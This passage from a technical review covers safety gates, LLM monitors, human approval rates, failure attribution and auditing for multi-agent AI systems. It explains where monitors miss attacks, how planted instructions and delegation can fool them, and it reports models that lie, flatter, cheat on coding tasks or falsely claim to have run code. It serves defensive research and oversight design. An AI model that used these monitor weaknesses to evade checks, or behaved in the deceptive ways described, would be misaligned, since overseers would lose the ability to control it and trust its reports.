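The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Yuan and colleagues derived the attacks from documented techniques, and the gate's patterns target largely the same techniques, so the test mainly confirms that the patterns work as intended. It gives little information about new attacks, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the gate may miss, or about harmful calls that contain no trick, such as a plain query for every customer's home address. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a gate that misses 6% of real attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 48.

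The false-alarm rate is also specific to the test. All six false alarms were database queries containing the word OR, which some attacks use to make a condition always true. A records specialist that looks up orders "by number OR email address" could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues suggest making an exception for the particular tool.

Aegis cannot check calls that bypass it. Its designers leave for future work the risk of one agent's output becoming another's input, which is the problem in the refund case. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add in *Auditable Agents* that the gate records which component made a call, but not the full chain of delegations behind it. The gate also produces signed records, which the section on auditing covers.

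### Rules written for one application

Aegis comes with general patterns for malicious text. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, instead provide a small language in which users write rules for their own application. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. One of their examples asks for confirmation before a money transfer to anyone outside the user's family. A rule for the refund case could look like this:

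```
rule @inspect_refusal
trigger
    send_refusal
check
    !policy_question_includes_condition
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the system is about to send a refusal and the question to the policy specialist left out the condition of the goods, a person has to approve the email. Besides requiring approval through `user_inspection`, a rule can stop the run, carry out a specified action or make the model reconsider its plan. The check is an ordinary program function. Although the rule acts at the tool call, the function can use the user's request and the trace of earlier steps. Someone has to write that function, though, and know that the condition of the goods matters.

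Wang and colleagues tested the language on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, with success rates of up to 79%. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios.

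They also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Of the programs that were not flagged, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary even in a test of risky requests.

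These results also overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks. Another test, in which a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules, is more informative about unfamiliar cases. The model received a tenth of the coding scenarios as examples, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. One rule generated for the robot banned all pouring, which would also prevent the robot from watering plants.

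Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, so speed is no reason to avoid either kind of rule. The main limit on using them is the attention their alarms require.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system makes 10,000 tool calls a day, 5 of them harmful. A gate catches 90% of the harmful calls and flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, as Aegis did.

- Harmful calls flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
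- Harmless calls flagged: 9,995 × 0.012 ≈ 120
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 / (4.5 + 120) ≈ 3.6%

A reviewer would open about 124 alarms a day, and about 4% would be real. At two minutes each, that is roughly four hours of work. One harmful call would still get through every two days.

Catching all five harmful calls would raise the share of real alarms only to 4%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alarms to be real, the gate could flag only about one harmless call in 2,200. Verifying a rate that low takes far more than 500 test calls.

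The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common harmful calls are. With 500 harmful calls a day instead of 5, about 80% of the alarms would be real. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless calls can therefore make a gate look much more useful than it will be in a system where harm is rare. Operators need to estimate how often harmful calls occur before choosing a threshold.

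### Language models as monitors

Fixed rules work poorly for actions that are acceptable only if the user wanted them. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies on a shared server, which the user may not have intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that handles such cases by having a language model judge each consequential action before it runs.

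This monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the monitor that a dangerous action is fine, and it removes the tools' outputs because they might contain planted instructions. When the engineers included both, the monitor got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When they gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

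The monitor works in two stages. First, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer. It is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the miss rate on 52 real actions that had gone too far. The last two columns apply those rates to the example of 10,000 calls.

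| | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls missed | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 850 | 0.5% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 9% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

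A false alarm is also less disruptive here than with a gate that calls a person every time, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to proceed. The software brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Delegation can mislead this monitor because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message in a subagent's context, making whatever the orchestrator requests look authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator delegates, while the user's message is still available for comparison. A second check reviews the subagent's actions before its report goes back, in case planted text took control of the subagent. If this check raises an alarm, the software still delivers the report but adds a warning.

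In the refund case, the software removes the database's reply, so the monitor cannot detect that the product was defective and would miss the error. The monitor is suited to catching unauthorized actions, but the refusal was authorized, even though it was wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a better way to test a monitor against new attacks than using a curated list. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the monitor against them. Apollo then tested the strengthened monitor on attacks Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement therefore carried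 over to unfamiliar attacks, but the miss rate gives little information about ordinary use, where such attacks are rare.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a similar reviewer. The main agent works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can change. When it needs to go beyond those limits, OpenAI can send the request to a separate agent instead of a person. In a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March 2026, this agent approved 99.1% of such requests. The company compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, so the figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what users would allow. Because the figure doesn't measure safety, OpenAI tested that separately, using partly synthetic data since its own traffic contained too few dangerous cases.

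### Training a model to answer questions about its own conduct

A monitor could also ask the model what it did, but models' reports of their own actions are unreliable. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026), a model claimed to have run code it had never run, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper describes a way to train the same model to give better answers.

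The researchers added an *observer* role to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. An overseer can ask the observer a question at any point in a conversation, such as whether the assistant really ran the code. The observer uses the same network as the assistant and has access to the internal states computed during the conversation, but it answers in the third person. The assistant never receives these questions or answers, so they do not affect its later replies.

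Training had two stages. In the first, the observer learned from two kinds of examples:

- **Predicting behavior.** The researchers sampled five of the assistant's replies to a prompt, and another model wrote a question and answer about them. The observer had to answer from the prompt alone.
- **Identifying a hidden trait.** The assistant received a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The observer had to explain the assistant's behavior without access to that instruction.

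In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason before answering. The observer either predicted how the assistant would behave if someone edited the prompt, or distinguished the assistant's likely behavior from alternatives based on other models' replies. In both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

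They then tested whether the observer could detect misconduct it had not been trained on, including flattery, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and false claims of having run code. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
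| Another, more capable model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A separate decoder translates the internal states into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same examples reached only 0.684 and 0.647. This is fair evidence that sharing a network with the assistant helps, beyond the effect of the training examples. The observer's advantage was largest for flattery and for answers that the model's own values had distorted. On lies under pressure, the best alternative did slightly better than the observer.

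The scores in the table are for answers the observer gave immediately. When it reasoned first, reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0.719 to 0.823, which only matched the 0.822 of a much larger model reading the transcript. The researchers suspect that a probability stated in words is too coarse a score.

The training also made the assistant easier to monitor by other means. Asking it directly scored 0.892 after training, up from 0.776. The cause is unclear, and the link between the assistant and the observer could also make monitoring harder, since an assistant that became deceptive might make the observer deceptive too. The researchers advise against using the observer's answers to train the assistant, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

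The evidence comes from one model answering yes-or-no questions, and the set of coding cheats had only 40 cases. The researchers did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning or test systems with several components. An observer in the records specialist could perhaps detect whether the report left out part of the database's reply, but one in the orchestrator could not, because the orchestrator never received that reply.

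### What people approve and when they step in

A person can approve a plan before the work starts, approve single actions, or watch the system work and interrupt it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to perform a single action but rejected 39% of plans. Users seem to read plans more carefully, but they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they catch more dangers when reviewing plans.

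Approving almost every request can also be correct if nearly all of them are harmless. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
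| Anthropic's automatic monitor | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They stopped only six that the monitor would have allowed. The experiment supports Anthropic's decision to make its monitor the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But the difference between the testers and the monitor is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people who approve out of habit.

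If the gate in the example passed its 4.5 harmful calls a day to reviewers who performed like these testers, they would stop about 0.6 a day. The share of harmful calls stopped by the "hold for a person" option would then be far below the gate's 90%. Reviewers whose only job is to check alarms may do better, and an operator can measure how well they do by inserting harmless test alarms, as the vendor did.

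Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). On the most complex tasks, the model paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

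Interrupting works only if the person notices the problem in time. A coding error often shows up in a failed test, and the user can undo the change. In the refund case, nothing looks wrong until the customer complains.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' systems made through its programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Human involvement appeared less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude estimated these figures from individual calls, which may not show every human review.

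If that 0.8% applied to the system with 10,000 calls a day, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce 80 requests a day. A customer-service system would probably produce more, since much of its work is sending emails. In the refund case, even a careful reviewer would have found the plan sensible (look up the order, check the policy, verify, reply). The reviewer could have caught the mistake in the email only by comparing the draft with the original database result.

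### Why checking each component is not enough

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, argues that a set of safe agents does not necessarily make a safe system. It describes six ways a multi-agent system can fail even when one organization controls all its agents. It rates an orchestrator with specialists as highly exposed to the first three in the table and somewhat exposed to the others. Its examples are hypothetical.

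| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all act on the figure |
| Failed communication | An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent tells the public to resume normal use, which overloads it |
| Shared blind spots | Five fraud checkers built on the same model all miss the same scheme |
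| Conformity | Agents planning a product launch adopt the first speaker's preference for social media and drop better options |
| Poor models of other agents | One agent orders extra stock for an expected surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, so the goods don't sell |
| Conflicting goals | Agents for different business units compromise on a shared deadline in a way that suits none of them |

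In the first example, a monitor on the purchasing agent would find that the order matches the forecast, and a monitor on the shipping agent would find that the trucks match the order, because each agent does its job correctly given its input. The pricing example is even harder to catch. The loss comes from the combination of two reasonable actions, so checking each agent's work separately would find no error.

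The refund case involves failed communication and a cascade, and perhaps conformity if the verifier accepts the others' conclusion without checking it. Each component could still pass a test of its own work. A monitor needs both the database's reply in step 3 and the policy in step 6 to judge whether the refusal is right, because that depends on how the two relate.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same problems the system misses. If so, adding a second monitor on that model would help less than its error rate alone suggests.

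Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often these failures occur, and they focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. Their list is most useful as a guide to what to test. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm a failure could do. For the refund system, the operator could disconnect the email tool and run complete cases with known answers, including defective goods between 30 and 90 days old, then count how many wrong refusals the monitors stop before step 8. Reid and colleagues also advise retesting any agent after a software update, since a new version of one model can change how the whole system behaves.

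## Finding which component caused a failure, and at which step

When no monitor catches a wrong refusal, the operator has to decide what to repair. In the refund case, the candidates include the records specialist's instructions, the orchestrator's questions and the verifier's checks. Failure attribution means identifying the one component and step that caused the failure. This is difficult because the mistake responsible can look like ordinary work, and a failed run often contains obvious mistakes that did no harm.

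### What goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a catalog of 14 failure modes in three groups. Six experts developed the categories while reading 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. Three annotators then labeled 15 of the traces in three rounds and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

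OpenAI's o1 model then applied the categories to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The shares below add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of all runs.

| Group | Share | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
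| Verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%) |

One of the 14 failure modes is *information withholding*. In Cemri and colleagues' example, an agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't request it, and its logins kept failing. Step 4 of the refund case is also information withholding. This mode is the rarest, with 0.85% of the labels, but it may be undercounted because an omission is hard to notice in a long log. When tested against the experts, o1 missed about 23% of the failure modes they had marked.

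*No or incomplete verification* fits step 7. In one run, a team of agents wrote a chess program that didn't work. The reviewing agents approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but none of the agents had tested it against the rules of chess. With the same underlying model, adding a check against the task's overall goal raised that system's success rate by 15.6%, and clearer role instructions raised it by 9.4%.

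A mistake can be common without doing much harm, so the shares in the table don't show which mistakes caused the failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that verification failures also appear often in MAST's successful runs. Their own data on attacks against agents has a similar problem. Of the attacks that succeeded, 84.9% had reached the agent through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

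### Two definitions of the responsible step

Most research on failure attribution uses Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 failed runs. Its labels identify the *decisive error*. To find it, imagine correcting one action, letting the run continue from there, and checking whether the failure becomes a success. If several corrections would work, the decisive error is the earliest. In symbols, with D(i) equal to 1 if correcting step i would rescue the run and 0 otherwise,

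decisive step = min { i : D(i) = 1 }

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a newer benchmark in which the responsible step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake doesn't make failure inevitable as long as a later component has the job of catching it. If a specialist invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, the responsible step is the verifier's.

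In the refund case, these definitions give different answers. Adding "reported defective" to the specialist's report would have led to a refund, so the decisive error is at step 4. But the verifier's job included checking the order record, and the system could still have recovered until the verifier approved the refusal. Under TraceElephant's definition, the responsible step is therefore step 7.

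Even the decisive error is debatable. If the orchestrator had asked for the order's age and condition at step 2, the specialist would probably have reported both. Whether this makes step 2 the decisive error depends on whether a general request for "the order" counts as a mistake.

The decisive error is usually the better starting point for a repair, because it leads to where the information was lost. But the verifier may be the better place to make the repair, since a verifier that reads the order record would also catch omissions by other components. A developer therefore needs to know about both steps.

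TraceElephant's definition is closer to how people assign blame within an organization, where someone who signs off on work shares responsibility for it. The definition works only if the verifier had the means to do its job. If the software never gave it the order record, the fault lies with whoever designed the handoff. The definition can also hide a bad specialist. If the records specialist omitted something in 50 runs and the verifier missed it every time, the statistics would attribute all 50 failures to the verifier and none to the specialist. The section on auditing covers blame between separate organizations.

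### Five ways to search a log

Researchers usually have a language model, called the judge, look for the responsible step. Chen and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Whole log at once.** The judge reads the complete log and names a component and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether the failure started there. It stops at the first yes.
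- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.
- **Navigating agent.** The judge has tools for listing the outputs of all steps and for opening the full input and output of any one step. It decides what to read next.
- **Counterfactual reruns.** The navigating agent proposes up to three candidates and writes what each step should have produced. The software replays the run up to a candidate, changes that step's input to steer it away from the error, and lets the system continue.

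Each of the simpler methods has a weakness. A judge that reads step by step has to recognize an error before reading about its consequences. In the refund case, it would have to object to "34 days old" before reading the policy. With binary search, one wrong early decision permanently rules out the right answer.

In the reruns for this comparison, Chen and colleagues watched only the next three steps after each change, because many systems failed later for other reasons even when the correction had worked. This tests whether a correction improves the system's behavior over those steps, but not whether the run would have succeeded, as the definition of a decisive error requires.

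### What judges miss without the inputs

In the tests published with the Who&When benchmark in 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. The step result is close to the 11.7% average for random guessing, which finds the right step in 19.1% of the benchmark's short, algorithm-generated runs and 4.2% of its long, hand-crafted ones.

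TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from two systems that answer general questions and one that repairs software. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over the three systems. The judge received the correct answer to each task or, for the software repairs, the test results.

| Method | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
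| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Navigating agent | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Navigating agent with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without the answer, the navigating agent found the step in 26.1% of runs, or 27.6% with reruns. The advantage of reruns is small in both cases, and the six or so extra runs out of 220 in the table could be chance.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the logs to measure how much the judge depends on complete ones. The metadata in the table below includes the components' instructions, the list of tools and the system's design.

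| What the navigating agent could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues report that full logs improve step accuracy by 76%. This is a relative improvement, from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points. Even with full logs, the judge got the step wrong in 70% of runs.

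The inputs mattered more than the metadata. In the refund case, a log of outputs would not include the defect report. Who&When's logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from them. This limits what any method can achieve on Who&When.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, the system with a fixed team under an orchestrator. The judge found the right step in 52% of runs when the error was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 8% when it was in the first. Early errors in this system often involve a bad plan or assignment, which may seem reasonable until a later step fails. Across the three systems, orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of failures.

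### The methods of August to October 2026

Newer methods try to follow an error through the run instead of judging each step separately. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the wrong final answer and works backward through the steps that supplied its information. The judge then reads these steps in order and marks where an error enters, where a component passes it on and where one corrects it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed action. Each search can propose two candidates, and the judge chooses among them by considering which correction would have made the run succeed. In the refund case, the backward search would lead from the email through the policy question to the report at step 4.

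In *DCFA* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues first list every minor deviation in the log. They connect two steps only if the judge decides that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The judge uses the resulting graph to pick a suspect. A second stage estimates how corrections to neighboring steps would affect the answer. This stage raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7%, but it also increased the time per run from 32 seconds to 300.

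In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) train a small network instead of prompting a large model. The network converts each step into numbers, combines them with information about the steps before and after and about the agent responsible, and estimates the probability that the step is the faulty one. They trained it on 3,208 runs from the TracerTraj dataset. On the dataset's 790 test runs, it identified the agent at fault in 81.0% and the faulty step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, it found the step in only 20.1% of runs. However, its probabilities helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the step in 22.3% of Who&When's runs by itself and in 43.5% when it also received them.

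Plain prompting has also improved, because the models used as judges are better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on Who&When with no special method. The next table compares step accuracy on that benchmark. The last column is the average across both kinds of run, weighted by the number of each.

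| Method | Judge | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 15.9% | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1-671B | 53.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| ASCon's probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | | | 43.5% |
| Error-propagation modeling | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Plain prompt | Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 44.0% |
| Plain prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.3% |

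Four different approaches have reached about the same accuracy, between 43% and 48%. The comparison is rough because DCFA uses the correct answer to the task, while Liao and colleagues' judge does not. The samples are also small. Judging by the percentages for plain prompting, Zheng and colleagues tested on only 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, so Opus 4.8's 39.3% represents 11 of the hand-crafted runs. Still, an operator choosing a method today should first try a strong model with a simple prompt, and adopt something more elaborate only if it does better on failures from their own system.

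A method's accuracy can also depend heavily on the model used as its judge. Liao and colleagues' system did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, and found the faulty step in only about 40% of the algorithm-generated runs with each. Liao and colleagues may have fitted its instructions to GPT-4o. Across six judges, DCFA averaged 44.8% on the algorithm-generated runs and 20.7% on the hand-crafted runs. Its best result on the hand-crafted runs was 24.1%, with GPT-5.

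Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the hidden states of small open models at the end of each step, and took the highest-scoring step as the one that caused the failure. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. A probe on a model with half a billion parameters still reached 36.5%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model contains the information but its answers do not reflect it. However, the probe was trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not, so the probe may have partly learned where errors tend to occur in that benchmark.

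### How far to trust the labels

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and people don't always agree on the label. In the first round of labeling for TraceElephant, the experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion and the final labels are unanimous, but some runs may still have had more than one defensible answer.

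Agreement can be higher when the categories are broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* classifies failures on software tasks by the kind of fault that caused them, including defects in the task itself. Human agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa. The study's automated system, AutoTriage, reached 0.83 when GPT-5.2 Codex was the judge and could run code and tests in a sandbox. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes. An operator who only needs to know which team should look at a failure may therefore get a fairly reliable answer even if the exact step is disputed.

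Another way to get labels is to cause failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. The researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, inserted an error there and let the system continue. They kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This method gives much better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion. TracerTraj, the dataset used to train ASCon, also relies on inserted errors and replays, according to *AgenTracer*, which introduced the dataset.

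Inserting an error can leave traces that let a method find it without diagnosing the failure. In one part of *Who&When Pro*, the agents wrote no reasoning after the inserted error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. On a second benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, but only because better results on inserted errors offset worse results on natural ones. On a third, labeling every agent as faulty tied with GPT-4.1 on a lenient score.

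These shortcuts would be useless on a real failure. Before trusting a method, operators can check whether it beats simple rules such as "always choose the last step", and test it on failures in their own systems that people have already diagnosed.

### When several errors combine

The definition of a decisive error assumes that one correction is enough. Suppose the records specialist omitted the defect and the policy specialist also had an outdated policy with no 90-day limit. The customer would get the money only if both mistakes were corrected, so neither step meets the definition, although both need repair.

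Wang and colleagues extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In their example, three agents had to find a character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, one agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking. At step 12, another agent invented a solution, and the system answered "k", although the missing character was a backtick. DCFA selects step 12 because correcting either earlier step would have helped but would not have solved the problem.

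This result comes from a model's estimate of what would have happened. The software corrects the log up to a given step, has a model predict the new answer, and measures how similar that answer is to the right one. It credits each step with the improvement over correcting only the steps before it. A late step can therefore get credit for a success that also depended on earlier corrections. In the refund example with two faults, correcting the specialist's report alone would not improve the predicted answer, so the policy correction at step 6 would get all the credit.

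A more direct test is to rerun the system with two steps corrected at a time. Eight steps give 28 pairs, which is manageable, but 50 steps give 1,225, so the investigator would first have to choose a few suspect steps.

### Reruns that vary by chance

None of the methods in the table of 2026 results reran a failed system. They used a model to read the log and, in some cases, predict the effect of a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should support a claim about what caused a failure with a real rerun, or at least with a method validated against real reruns. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working system partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other model found three.

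Rerunning once is not enough, because the outcome may change by itself. Suppose a less consistent version of the refund system refuses the refund in 70% of runs on this case. An investigator tries a correction at each of the eight steps and reruns the system once for each. Even if none of the corrections had any effect, the chance of at least one refund would be

1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94

or 94%. Taking the earliest success makes this worse. The chance that step 1, 2 or 3 seems to fix the problem before the investigator even gets to step 4 is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

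The investigator should compare repeated runs with and without the correction, as in the earlier tests of messages. If 6 of 20 unchanged runs and 18 of 20 corrected runs end in a refund, the correction raises the refund rate by 60 percentage points, give or take about 24.

The reruns also have to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always behaved identically to one another. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved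 and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

Comparing an unedited restored run with the original, step by step, revealed the problem. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed it, as would comparing final results, which were the same in every case. If another company hosts the model, exact repetition may be impossible, and the investigator then has to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

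Correcting a message may also leave other effects of the same error in place. If the records specialist had also written "no defect" into a shared customer file, restoring the phrase in its report would leave the orchestrator with a report and a file that conflict. The investigator would have to restore the file too, or restart from a point before the specialist changed it.

For the less consistent refund system, a complete test could produce these invented results:

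| Change | Refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Step 2: ask for the order's age and condition | 17 |
| Step 4: report "34 days old, reported defective" | 18 |
| Step 5: ask whether any orders have a longer limit | 9 |
| Step 7: compare the refusal with the database's reply | 16 |

The difference for step 5 could easily be due to chance. Changing any one of steps 2, 4 and 7 would prevent most of the wrong refusals, and the small differences among those three are weak evidence of which is best. To choose among them, the operator could try each change on other cases, including orders that are past the limit and have no defect. A verifier that has become too strict might block correct refusals, which reruns of this one failure would not show.

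## Auditing a system from its records after the event

An operator diagnosing a failure can change the system and run it again, but an outside auditor usually arrives later and has only the records. Suppose the customer in the refund case complains to a consumer agency three months after the refusal. The agency has to establish what happened, whether the shop broke a rule and who was responsible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues call a system *accountable* if an auditor can answer these questions from its records. They argue that a system must be auditable before it can be accountable.

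### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues list five conditions, each of which supplies one part of the auditor's conclusion. The failures in the last column are invented.

| Condition | Question it answers | How it could fail in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists the database query but not the reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log contains the email but not an earlier draft that a check blocked |
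| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | The log contains the verifier's approval but not the verifier's input |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log contains the query but not which component asked for it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the records? | The log is complete, but any employee could have edited it |

A log can include every action but have too little information about each one. The refund case has five actions that matter for an audit: two delegations, the database query, the verifier's approval and the email. Suppose an auditor needs the component's name, the time, the input and the output for each action. A log that records only the names and times covers all five actions but has only half of the details the auditor needs.

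Lifecycle coverage concerns whether a log records the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handoffs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second. Without those phases, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the check. If the log contains no approval, the auditor also can't tell whether nobody approved the email or the software didn't record the approval. Marking the start and end of every phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues consider the problem open.

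A system can meet one condition well and the rest poorly. Nian and colleagues describe a logging scheme by Ojewale and colleagues (2026) whose records are well protected against tampering, but those records cover how a company trains and deploys a model, not the tool calls and delegations in a run.

The conditions also depend on each other. If the auditor can't trust the records, the other four conditions are of little use, and a rule about an action is uncheckable if the action is missing from the log. This suggests an order for the work:

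1. Find out whether anyone could have altered the records, and check them for alterations.
2. Reconstruct the actions and the phases they belonged to.
3. List the rules that applied at the time, with the facts needed to check each one.
4. Decide for each rule whether the system followed it, broke it, or left too little evidence.
5. For each violation, trace the request back through every component and company to the person who started it.

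Nian and colleagues have not carried out a complete audit of a working system this way. They argue that any sixth condition would either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how auditors can collect evidence, but they have no formal proof. They also give no guidance on how complete a record has to be in practice.

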